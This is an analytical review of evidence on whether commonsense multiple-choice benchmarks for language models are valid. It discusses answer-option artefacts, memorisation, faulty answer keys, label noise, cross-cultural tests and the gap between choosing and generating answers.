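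The study's version of the choices-only test removed everything before the endings except the first words of an unfinished sentence, such as "He". The study tested ten models, two of them with both scoring methods. On average, 68% of a model's answers stayed the same without the question, and replacing the question with "Lorem ipsum" filler text gave a similar result. For 18% of the questions, all ten models chose the correct ending without the question. Ten independent random guessers would all be right on about one question in a million.

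The researchers concluded that the question plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases, and that nobody should use HellaSwag in its current state. The first conclusion goes further than the evidence. Suppose a person reads the opening about the dough, expects the man to cut it, and picks that ending. Given only the endings, the same person picks it again because the others are odd. The answer is the same both times, even though the person used the question the first time.

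### How much of a score survives

It is more informative to compare accuracies than to count unchanged answers. The share of a model's above-chance accuracy that survives without the question is

(choices-only accuracy − chance) ÷ (full accuracy − chance).

Chizhov and colleagues don't report this ratio, but it can be calculated from their accuracies. For Gemma 3 12B, it is about 73% on HellaSwag, 74% on PIQA and zero on WinoGrande, where the model falls to chance without the sentence. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with a different model five years ago. The answer choices alone often give away the answer in HellaSwag and PIQA, but not in WinoGrande.

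The ratio measures how much of a model's above-chance accuracy it could get from the options alone, not how often it uses shortcuts. A model that gets 73% of its above-chance accuracy without the question may still solve every complete item by reading the question, just as a person who could have guessed a quiz answer may know it.

The scoring method also changes the ratio a good deal. In the audit, another model, OLMo 2 32B, got 87% of HellaSwag right with the question and 65% without it under log-likelihood scoring, a ratio of (65 − 25) ÷ (87 − 25), or about 65%. When the same model saw all four endings and replied with a number, it got 86% and 50%, which lowers the ratio to 41%. The two methods give almost the same accuracy with the question, so the ordinary score doesn't reveal this difference. Without the question, log-likelihood scoring just ranks endings by how probable they are as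 text, which favours the human-written one. A model may not act on that preference when it is asked to choose an ending.

### Memorised test items

A model might also succeed when shown only the answer choices because it has memorised published test items. It would then recognise the right ending without the question, even if nothing were wrong with the item itself.

Balepur and colleagues tested for memorisation with three altered prompts. They kept the question but replaced all four options with the right answer, left the options blank, or omitted them, and then had the model give a letter. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could beat the baseline. Across four models and three datasets, this happened once, by a small margin. But a model that had memorised the wording of the right answer without its letter would not beat the baseline on any of these prompts, and could still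 do well on the choices-only test.

In the HellaSwag audit, Chizhov and colleagues noted that models sometimes chose the same wrong ending with and without the question. Memorising the answer key would not explain these repeated mistakes. For three of the small models, including Pythia 1B, repeated mistakes outnumbered repeated correct answers. This evidence against memorisation is weaker for the stronger models, which made few mistakes to repeat. When Qwen 2.5 32B replied with a number, it chose the same wrong ending both times in only 3% of cases.

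The later version of the audit adds a check on near-duplicates, since some validation questions closely resemble questions in HellaSwag's training set. The researchers measured how close each validation question was to the most similar training questions, and compared questions on which a model kept its answer with those on which it changed its answer. They found no significant difference in closeness, though the models they report in this check have fewer than 2 billion parameters.

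For recent models, the most direct evidence comes from the examination for judges, whose questions and answer key went online in July 2024. Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each question and asked models to reproduce it. The examiner made up the wording of these options, so a model can't work it out from knowledge of the law. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests that they had seen some of the material. However, when the question text was removed, they answered those questions no better than the rest. This comparison is uncertain by roughly 20 points in either direction, so memory could still have a moderate effect.

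Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the results on older models, but this may not hold for current frontier models on HellaSwag or PIQA.

### Why a cleaned benchmark may still leak

Chizhov and colleagues used their audit to build a cleaner subset of HellaSwag, called GoldenSwag. They first removed items with faulty grammar, a nonsensical question or correct answer, a disputed key or several good endings. They then removed items whose endings differed too much in length, and finally those that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without seeing the question. That left 1,525 items, 15% of the original set. The larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag when shown the questions. The smaller models now fell below chance if the questions were hidden.

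Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with a different test in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They trained a model to pick the right option without seeing the question, using the benchmark's own training questions or, if it had none, half of its test questions. On questions it had not seen in training, the model scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, so by this test the cleaned benchmark is worse than the original.

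When a model sees only the answer options, prompting and training give different results because they measure different things. Prompting tests whether the options the model already prefers tend to be right, while training tests whether any learnable pattern separates right options from wrong ones, including patterns that contradict the model's preferences. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test where chance is 10%, Qwen3-4B scored 23% when prompted with the options alone and 41% after training on them.

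The last step in making GoldenSwag, which removed questions that ten models got right without seeing the question, also made a fall in the prompted scores almost inevitable. The endings those models prefer are wrong more often in the questions that remain, and a trained classifier can learn to avoid them. A score below chance is therefore also a sign that the options carry information about the answer. If a model's favourite ending is right only 10% of the time, someone who avoids it and picks at random from the other three will be right 30% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

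The cleaning removed grammatical errors but left the main source of cues in place, since people still wrote the right endings and GPT the wrong ones. It may even have helped the classifier by removing badly written human endings that looked like machine text, though Chandak and colleagues don't test this explanation.

A trained classifier's score, like a hypothesis-only score, describes the dataset. It is a lower bound on how well the best possible classifier could separate the options. Nobody trains a frontier model on thousands of GoldenSwag's options before testing it. Without such training, the model may be unable to identify which pattern predicts the right answer, or may not use such patterns at all.

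Ovcharov's results suggest that strong models can find cues in the answer options without seeing the question, at least in law. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, only the options of all 11,990 questions in eight random orders, and dropped every question it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20% without the question, but GPT-5.6 scored 52% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49%. Most of the other models he tested scored little higher than they would have by favoring certain answer positions. HellaSwag's original adversarial filtering also left cues that stronger models could use.

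The wording of the options may matter more than any filter. Ovcharov ran the same test on LEXam, another collection of law questions, and models scored at chance. LEXam's options are combinations such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it. WinoGrande's options are pairs of names, which are similarly uninformative on their own. In HellaSwag and PIQA, by contrast, each option describes an action that a reader can judge as sensible or not without seeing the question.

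### Working out the missing question

A model that picks the right ending because it is tidier than the others does not use common sense. But a model may also succeed by working out what the question was, which takes knowledge and inference. A person who saw the options "umbrella", "sunglasses", "snow boots" and "raincoat" would guess that the question was about weather, but would not know what kind of weather.

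Balepur and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having models work in two steps, first writing a question to fit the options and then answering it. This worked about as well as choosing directly, and on HellaSwag it worked better for three of the four models. To check that the invented question mattered, they replaced it with an unrelated one from the test, and accuracy fell in 11 of 12 cases.

The researchers then read a sample of the questions that Llama 2 had invented for ARC. In 43 cases, the invented question made sense and led the model to the correct answer, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original. When the model answered wrongly, the invented question never had the same meaning as the original. No invented question matched the original word for word, which counts against simple recall. But more than half of the 43 questions differed in meaning from the original, so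 working out the original question can't fully explain the model's correct answers.

Newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models with and without this reasoning on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Reasoning raised accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the question, and in 15 when they saw only the options. Every model beat chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Giving GPT-5 Mini more room to reason made its reasoning longer but barely improved its accuracy. These results suggest that reasoning does not mainly help models exploit the options, because the gains should then have been larger when models saw only the options.

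The researchers took 180 examples of reasoning by models that saw only the answer choices on ARC, and sorted them by strategy. Some used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, and these cues were more common with wrong answers than with right ones. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for what the options had in common or guessed the question. When models guessed the question and then chose the right answer, their guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When they chose the wrong answer, it matched 9% and 13% of the time.

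A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer, so the researchers treat it as weak evidence. They checked it by adding oddities to 42 questions, such as listing the right answer twice. The three models they examined always either mentioned the oddity or changed their answer. This shows the reasoning reflects obvious cues, but a slight preference for human-sounding text might never appear in it.

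One of their cases shows how a model's reasoning can help to repair a question. The question was what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong.

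Inferring the question from the answer choices is a better sign of competence than spotting the odd one out, but the item is still flawed. A question about what happens after someone rolls out dough is meant to test whether the model can predict the next step. If the model can reconstruct the scene from the endings, the item tests a different inference, and the score no longer shows that the model can predict what comes next.

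### Whether models use these cues when they can see the question

A model that can exploit a cue might not rely on it once it can read the question, as tests with rewritten SNLI premises showed. Subtracting choices-only accuracy from full accuracy therefore doesn't measure "real" common sense.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, sought a more direct test using pairs of questions with the same two options but different right answers. Such a pair might be "What dries a wet path?" and "What fills a rain barrel?", each with the options "sunshine" and "rain". As with Winograd twins, a model that ignores the part that differs, here the question, gets 50%.

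A computer searched 7,611 questions from six existing benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, PIQA and SocialIQA, for pairs in which the right answer to each question closely matched a wrong option for the other. It then selected as many pairs as possible without using any question twice, which gave 820 questions. Each question's two options are both right answers to real questions, which removes any general difference between right and wrong options.

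They ran 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on the original questions and on the pairs, and compared the rankings. If a model's rank depended on cues in the options, it should have dropped on the pairs, but none dropped far. Kendall's tau, which measures the agreement between the two rankings, was 0.88 with five worked examples and 0.91 with ten. Tau is the number of pairs of models that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.88 means that 62 kept their order and 4 swapped.

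This is good evidence that choices-only cues did not determine which of these models ranked highest. It is weaker evidence of how good any of them were, because cues that raised every score equally would leave the rankings unchanged. The six collections also leave out HellaSwag, where the cues seem to be strongest.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives another reason not to treat every choices-only success as a flaw. It flags shortcuts by a majority vote of three strong models that answer without seeing the question, and takes into account how they succeed. Models did much better on questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly worse on questions flagged for shortcuts than on the others. If shortcuts were inflating scores, we would expect models to do better on the flagged questions, although those questions may also be harder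 or have other faults.

Some evidence also supports the critics. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared five ways of presenting questions to 27 models on 15 benchmarks, mostly outside common sense. Multiple-choice scores were a good predictor of performance without options when the models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. They were a poorer predictor when the models could also reason afterwards. Models seem to benefit from the options even when they can read the question, though they may be doing anything from picking up on an artefact to sensibly eliminating bad answers.

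## When the marked answer is not the commonsense one

An answer key marks one option per question as right. That works if people with ordinary common sense would all pick the same option, and the critics' second premise is that they often wouldn't. The key may be wrong, or it may allow only one of several reasonable answers. The HellaSwag audit left it unclear how often questions have several reasonable answers, because its labellers hardly agreed on which other endings were as good as the marked one. For other benchmarks, researchers have put the questions to larger groups of people.

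### Rating each answer by itself

Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, took 125 questions each from SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA. They reasoned that the right answer should be the one people find most plausible, and that a person can judge this without seeing the alternatives. Each rater therefore saw only one option per question and rated it from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each option, for 5,000 ratings in all. On 22.4% of the questions in each benchmark, the option with the highest average rating was not the one marked correct.

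One SocialIQA question says that Ash redeemed themselves by retaking a test they had failed, and asks how Ash will feel. "Proud" had an average rating of 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but the answer key marks one of the two lower-rated options as correct. Palta and colleagues class the question as ambiguous because a reader has to assume something it doesn't state. Ash might be mainly relieved after dreading a second failure, or mainly proud after weeks of study. Ambiguity and options that don't fit the question were the most common faults in questions with this kind of mismatch. The researchers also examined an equal number of other questions and found no prominent fault in most of them.

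The 22.4% overstates how many keyed answers are wrong. One of the five raters gave "relieved" a 2, and a 5 from that person would have tied it with "proud". The averages for each benchmark imply that the keyed answer trailed by only about half a point on the mismatched questions, a small gap with five raters. Palta and colleagues also had five to ten other people choose from the full set of options. Their choice matched the key on more than 87% of all questions and about 70% of the mismatched ones. The ratings and the choices therefore both differ from the key on only 6 or 7% of the sample, which is a better estimate of how many keyed answers are wrong for these raters, all of whom were in the United States.

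Commonsense questions may be unclear more often than academic ones. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), a small language model flagged 18.4% of CommonsenseQA items as having an unclear question or unclear options, compared with 2.8% of MMLU items. A person would still need to check whether the flagged items are faulty.

The mismatched questions lower scores. GPT-4 matched the answer key on 82% of SocialIQA questions and 84% of CommonsenseQA questions, but on 90% and 92% once the mismatched questions were left out. People's scores also rose, by about five points. On the mismatched SocialIQA questions, the average model dropped 30 points and people dropped 23, but on the mismatched CommonsenseQA questions, the average model dropped 19 points and people dropped 22. Palta and colleagues say that models lost more than people did on the mismatched questions, which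 is true of the average model only on SocialIQA.

### A noise audit

If five people label a sentence and one dissents, that person may have misread it or may sincerely disagree. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) tried to break such variation into parts using a framework from a 2021 book on human judgement by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors. They audited two benchmarks, their own theory-based test, which six people labelled, and ComVE, a set of short sentences such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple". For ComVE, 244 crowd workers judged 2,000 sentences plausible or implausible, with five labels per sentence.

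The method starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each sentence, filled with 1 for plausible and 0 for implausible.

- Level noise is the standard deviation of the row averages. It is high if some people are much readier than others to call things plausible.
- Pattern noise is high if some sentences divide people and others don't. In the version that Kejriwal and colleagues prefer, they take the standard deviation of the labels in each column, and then the standard deviation of those figures across columns.
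- The residual is whatever variation the first two leave unexplained.

The square of the total unwanted noise is the sum of the squares of level noise and pattern noise, plus the residual. On the true-or-false version of the theory-based test, level noise was between 0.02 and 0.05, pattern noise about 0.22 or 0.23, and the total between 0.33 and 0.35. So people were about equally lenient overall but differed over particular items. By this definition, pattern noise makes up about 44% of the squared total and the residual more than half, although Kejriwal and colleagues describe pattern noise as dominant.

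None of the three parts isolates plain error, because a slip and a sincere disagreement look the same in the table. The raw counts for ComVE are more helpful. All five workers agreed on 1,249 sentences, one dissented on 497, and 254 split three to two. Suppose every sentence had one obvious answer and workers slipped at random 9% of the time, the rate that would produce the observed number of unanimous sentences. About 617 sentences would then have one dissenter, and 134 would split three to two. The actual number of three-to-two splits is nearly twice that. Random slips could therefore explain much of the disagreement, but some sentences attract far more of it than others, either because they are easy to misread or because people differ about the answer. One such sentence was "a dog plays volleyball", which Kejriwal and colleagues suggest is more plausible to athletic dog owners.

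They then tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each group, using both the workers' majority vote and the published key.

| Workers' labels | Sentences in ComVE | ChatGPT against majority vote | ChatGPT against published key |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 1,249 | 95% | 95% |
| Four to one | 497 | 90% | 86% |
| Three to two | 254 | 70% | 76% |

Where people disagree, ChatGPT's score differs by four to six points depending on whether its answers are compared with the majority vote or the published key. Over the whole benchmark, weighting each group by its size, it scores about 90% either way. But the sentences on which people split three to two make up only 13% of the total and account for about 40% of its errors against the majority vote and about 32% against the published key.

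Kejriwal and colleagues also scored each of the six labellers of the theory-based test against the majority answer of the other five. These scores had margins of error of 3 to 5 points, which the paper presents as a sign of noisy labels. But any score near 88% on about 300 questions has a margin of error that large, regardless of how good the answer key is.

### Common sense as agreement in a population

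A more radical response is to give up the idea of a correct answer. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) treat common sense as what members of a community believe and know that others believe. Their data came from 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, who each rated 50 of 4,407 short statements. They said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would.

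A person's consensus score is the share of statements on which their own opinion matches the majority's. Their awareness score is the share on which they predict the majority's opinion correctly. The overall score, called commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Someone who agrees with the majority on 40 of 50 statements and correctly predicts the majority's view on 45 scores 80% for consensus and 90% for awareness, which gives a combined score of √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85%. A respondent can earn credit for one part and not the other. Of 21 people asked about "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed. Claude 3 Opus disagreed but predicted that most people would agree, so it lost credit for consensus and gained it for awareness.

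The median person scored 79.4%, so a typical person disagrees with the majority on roughly one statement in five. Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the same questions and compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that person had rated. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, did better than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus did better than about a third. Most of the models date from 2022 to 2024 and the newest is GPT-5, so the result is weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026. People had a small advantage because their own votes helped decide the majority, but an alternative calculation that addressed this gave similar results.

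This measure does not assess whether a belief is correct. If most people in a community believe that lightning never strikes the same place twice, a model that rejects this false claim loses marks on consensus. The measure also does not test inference, because its statements come without any situation to reason about.

It also still scores each individual against a single answer per statement, now set by majority vote, so a 12–9 split counts as much as a unanimous one. The study's second half instead compares the whole spread of human opinion with the spread of a model's answers.

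The choice of statements also matters a great deal. Some are as simple as "A ball is round", but 38% come from books of aphorisms, political campaign emails and news media. One is that abolishing the police is an extreme stance taken by Democrats. A model can answer that one differently from most Americans and still answer correctly about everyday facts such as the shape of a ball. Nguyen and colleagues report that almost all the models scored significantly higher on just the statements of fact, or just the statements about the physical world. The "below the median human" result therefore partly reflects opinions, and does not show that the models lack everyday knowledge.

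### Everyday knowledge from place to place

Nearly all the people in these studies were in the United States, so even perfect agreement among them would not make an answer key valid elsewhere. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries built *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties. Its main part has 100 two-option questions in each of 136 varieties, written directly in that language and checked by at least one native speaker. A second part has 103 four-option questions, translated from English into 131 varieties, which the researchers tried to keep free of local culture.

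The builders count a question as culturally specific if it uses words that don't translate well into English, describes local traditions or sayings, or has an answer that probably varies by region, as with traffic rules and social norms. About 60% of the questions in the main part qualify. That figure overstates how much the answers differ, because a reader can answer many of these questions without knowing the local dish or custom they mention.

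Translation can invalidate an answer key even when the facts are the same everywhere. The builders had to drop an English question about whether sugar melts or dissolves, because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. They dropped two questions about compass directions from the Ekpeye version, since that language has no words for north, south, east or west. Urhobo has colour terms only for red, white and black, so the translator borrowed words for blue and yellow. In two of the contributed datasets, labels were also often reversed by mistake, and the builders noticed only because they spot-checked some easy questions.

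Some models average over 90% across languages on each part, but even the best scores in some languages are much lower. On the translated questions, the best model for Ekpeye gets about a third right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In Lingala, the best models score 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the locally written ones. The gap is larger than it looks because the translated questions have four options and the locally written ones have two. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 89% and 44%.

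The builders read this as a sign that models know the language better than the culture. That is plausible, but the local questions also vary in difficulty between languages. The best score is just 70% in Sundanese, where only 6% of the questions are culturally specific, but 100% in Tunisian Arabic, where all of them are. A low score in one language could reflect missing cultural knowledge, weak command of the language, harder questions or a poor answer key.

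### What a faulty key does to a score

Suppose a test has 100 two-option questions, and the answer key is wrong on 10 of them. One system has faultless common sense. Another has weaker common sense, but its developers trained it on questions by the same writers, and it has learnt some of their recurring mistakes.

| System | Marks on 90 sound questions | Marks on 10 faulty questions | Score | Questions truly answered correctly |
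|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100 |
| Has learnt the key's quirks | 84 | 8 | 92% | 86 |

Under the faulty key, the system that answers every question correctly ranks below one that gives 14 wrong answers. A system can score above 90% on this test only by giving wrong answers that the key marks as correct.

Something similar happens in practice, at least with images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected the labels on a set of difficult photographs and rescored the best of 103 image classifiers. The model gained marks on 26% of the images originally marked wrong and lost marks on 13% of those originally marked right, because its answers there had matched labels for things that weren't in the photographs. Its score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, so an overall score can be nearly correct even when many individual answers are marked incorrectly.

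Faulty answer keys make scores misleading, but they usually lower a model's score unless it has learnt the keys' mistakes. GPT-4's results on the SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA questions fit this pattern, although questions whose marked answer is not the commonsense one may also be harder for other reasons. A critic who claims that faulty keys inflate scores would need evidence that models reproduce the mistakes.

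### Whether the ranking survives

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that errors in the answer key lower every model's score, so they may not change the ranking. Suppose a fraction f of the keyed answers on a two-option test is wrong, and a model has the same probability p of giving the truly right answer whether or not the key is wrong. Its expected score is f + (1 − 2f)p. If a tenth of the key is wrong, models that are truly right 95% and 85% of the time score 86% and 78% on average. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from ten points to eight, so it takes more questions to detect.

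Palta and colleagues' results for nine models allow a rough check on commonsense questions. Leaving out the mismatched questions raised almost every score by 3 to 10 points. On SocialIQA, the only change in the models' order was a broken tie for first place. On CommonsenseQA, only the top two models changed places, GPT-4 and Yi 34B, which were one or two questions apart. For image classifiers, *Hard or Mislabeled?* gives a Kendall's tau of 0.90 between the original and corrected rankings, so about 95% of pairs of models kept their order.

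The reply fails when the faults favour some systems over others. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes such a case in a different field, turning plain-language questions into database queries. Researchers corrected part of a popular benchmark called BIRD and retested 16 systems, which moved five places in the ranking on average and as many as nine. *SALUS* (2026), another audit of BIRD, estimates that 37% of its development questions contain errors, so many that a ranking based on them can't reliably separate the top system from the next 20. The ranking on BIRD's hidden test questions agrees with the development ranking more closely than such noisy data should allow. One possible reason is that both sets share annotation quirks, so systems that learn them score better on both, though *SALUS* lists other explanations. No comparable correction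 exists for the main commonsense benchmarks.

The reply is also weaker for models with nearly perfect scores. As models improve, they get fewer sound questions wrong, so faulty questions account for a larger share of their remaining errors. On another set of difficult images, about half the best classifier's apparent errors were on pictures for which the key had no correct answer. If 6% of a benchmark's keyed answers are wrong, two models that both score around 93% may differ mainly in how often their answers happen to match the mistakes.

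## Choosing an answer and producing one

The critics' third premise is that choosing an answer is a different ability from producing one. Even a benchmark with no artefacts and no errors in its answer key would test only whether a model can choose from a list.

### The two tasks

Chandak and colleagues define the difference formally. Let Q be a question, S the set of all finite responses, and A the subset of responses in S that answer Q correctly.

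- In generation, the model receives only Q and returns a response. It succeeds if the response belongs to A.
- In discrimination, the model receives Q, one member of A and several distractors from outside A. It succeeds if it picks the member of A.
- In verification, the model receives Q and a single response, and has to decide whether that response belongs to A.

A perfect verifier can also choose perfectly, by checking each option and picking the one that passes. The reverse may not be true, because a perfect chooser relies on a guarantee that one of the options is right. It could always pick the best of four options without knowing whether the best is good enough.

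Whether generation is harder than verification depends on the size of A. If only one answer is right, a perfect generator can verify any response by comparing it with its own, while a perfect verifier might have to test a huge number of candidates to find that answer. Generation gets easier as A grows, because a system that drew responses at random from S and verified each one would need |S| ÷ |A| attempts on average. For example, it is easy to name something that gets wet in the rain, but harder to decide whether a car parked under a bridge does.

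Everyday questions often have many right answers. Suppose Mara is leaving her house empty for two weeks in January, and the question is what she should do before she goes. The options are to leave the heating on low so that the pipes don't freeze, to open the bedroom windows, to fill the bath, or to switch on the oven. Someone who would never have thought of the pipes will still recognise the right answer, because the option mentions them. Mara has to decide without a list of options, and remembering the pipes may be the hard part.

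But removing the options doesn't fix this question, because they focus it on one piece of knowledge. Without them, a person might reply that Mara should empty the fridge, which is sensible but doesn't show whether they would think of the pipes. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half the questions in an academic benchmark when they kept only those that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer.

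### Choi's argument about everyday inference

Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, gives reasons to think that generation matters for common sense in particular. Her example is an optical illusion by the psychologist Roger Shepard, which shows two monsters in a tunnel. People see at once that one is chasing the other, and that the pursuer is hostile and the other afraid, even though the two faces are identical. Her argument runs as follows:

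1. People make such inferences immediately, without listing and weighing alternatives. Nobody first considers whether the monsters are running backwards or standing on one foot, and it can take effort even to think of unlikely alternatives.
2. The space of possible inferences is infinite, because people can always combine concepts into new ones.
3. A fixed set of labels therefore can't represent everything that people infer. That takes the full range of language.
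4. There are also too many possible descriptions for any system to examine them one by one.
5. A system with common sense should therefore generate its inferences directly, word by word.

Choi's conclusion is about how to build reasoning systems. Her main example is COMET, a language model trained on more than 1.3 million everyday facts and rules. When told that Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches, COMET predicted that he wanted to start a fire. Choi says that benchmarks usually present reasoning as a choice among fixed labels, in stark contrast to how people reason, but she uses this to argue for a different kind of model.

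To reach a conclusion about evaluation, a critic has to add a premise. The premise that a test must use the same mental process as the ability it measures is too strong, since a multiple-choice vocabulary test can give a fair idea of how well someone speaks a language, although nobody speaks by choosing among four words. A more plausible premise is that success at choosing answers is poor evidence of success at generating them. This is an empirical claim, and facts about how people draw inferences don't settle it.

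The point about labels also applies more to NLI, which has the same three labels for every item, than to HellaSwag, which has new endings for each question. Those endings could be any sentence. Four of them can't cover everything that might happen next, but every test only samples from what it is meant to cover.

The computer scientist Xiang Ren does apply the distinction to evaluation. In an interview with Dawson (2020), in *New Test Reveals AI Still Lacks Common Sense*, he said that earlier studies had mostly tested "discriminative common sense", where a machine has to search only four or five candidates. Dawson's example asks where adults use glue sticks, with the options classroom, office and desk drawer. The intended answer is the office, and a model only has to prefer it to two alternatives. (Teachers are adults too, so this question may also have a faulty key.)

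### Whether choosing is easier

Models can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* credits the options only with accuracy gains beyond what guessing would add. For example, a model that scores 60% without options should score 70% with four options if it guesses on the questions it got wrong. If it scores 82%, the paper credits the options with the other 12 points.

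Models seem to gain more from answer options than lucky guessing can explain. Chandak and colleagues tested models on graduate-level science questions that had four options and that people judged to have a single answer. Scores dropped by over 20% when the options were removed, and the best models then scored 60%. With the options, those models must have scored at least 75%, compared with the 70% expected if they knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest.

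Much of the benefit of multiple choice may come from comparing the options. Chandak and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on competition mathematics by showing it each option separately. They gave credit only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. It scored about 50%, close to the 52% it scored when it wrote its own answers and well below its ordinary multiple-choice score.

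Recognising a fact is also often easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models generally learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state the invented ones much faster than the ability to confirm them. The researchers found a similar gap with real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could often recognise older or less widely reported results that they could not produce.

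The difficulty of recognizing a correct answer depends on the alternatives. As Davidson and colleagues point out, it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". They also found a case in which recognition was worse than recall. After further training had replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models generated only the new answer, but answered "yes" to yes-or-no questions about both versions. The models did not have to choose between the two, so this doesn't show that they would have failed a multiple-choice item.

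Choosing an answer can be very hard for a model when the wrong options are close to the right one. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, asked GPT-4 to pick the right summary of a document. It was right every time when the wrong summaries were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People remained consistently accurate.

### The generative AI paradox

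That result comes from a larger study of whether models understand what they can produce. People can usually understand far more than they can produce, but West and colleagues proposed that generative models can learn to produce expert-looking output without understanding it to the same degree. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA, HellaSwag and PIQA.

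For each dataset, the models both wrote answers and chose them from lists. Crowd workers judged whether the written answers were correct, and also did the multiple-choice version themselves. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them, and on seven of those, both models did. Workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to the human ones, partly because GPT-4's were longer and more elegant.

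The researchers also questioned models about their own writing. For HellaSwag, a model received an ending, wrote a scene that could lead up to it, and then picked the best ending for that scene. The researchers kept only the scenes and other texts that people had judged correct, but the models still made frequent errors and were less accurate than people on the same questions. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, and then answered that they had sketched only one design.

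These results count against the assumption that writing an answer is the stricter test. On many of these datasets, GPT-4 matched or beat people at writing answers but did worse than they did at choosing them. A model trained on vast amounts of human text may be especially good at producing something that reads like a competent answer.

But the two tests also had different scoring rules. A written answer passed if workers found it acceptable, while a multiple-choice answer had to match the key. The human score for writing came from workers' ratings of the datasets' existing reference answers, not from new answers by the people who took the multiple-choice test. West and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

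The paradox is also about how models compare with people, so it can hold even if a model is better at choosing an answer than at producing one. In the study's image experiments, the systems that chose pictures were more accurate than the separate systems that generated them, but they still did worse than people.

Later evidence is mixed. *GuessBench* (2025) used structures built in Minecraft. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced an acceptable picture of a named structure in 80 of 100 cases but identified only 40% of structures from pictures. Much of this gap could arise because many different pictures of a windmill are acceptable, but only one name for it is correct. Davidson and colleagues' findings on newer models mostly show the opposite pattern. Neither study repeats the 2023 experiment on commonsense questions, and GPT-4's results are too old to show whether current frontier models have the same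 weakness.

Writing an answer can be a stricter or looser test than choosing one, depending on how many answers the marker accepts and how plausible the wrong options are. Suggesting something kind to say to a grieving colleague is easy, since hundreds of replies would do. It may be harder to pick the one tactless message from four that all sound sympathetic.

### Letters and positions

Multiple-choice tests also require skills unrelated to the question, such as handling option letters and treating every position alike. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position, and counted the questions on which a model did not always pick the same option. They used 1,140 academic questions from MMLU and 1,172 school science questions from ARC.

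| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU answers that changed | ARC accuracy | ARC answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

These are small models, and frontier models may change their answers less often. A model that doesn't know an answer has to guess, and its guess may well depend on the order of the options, so weaker models would change more answers even if they handled the format perfectly. The changes therefore don't mean that a fifth or more of the MMLU scores are spurious. When Hanna and Feng took each model's most common answer across the rotations, MMLU accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 2.8 points, so the order affects individual answers much more than the overall score.

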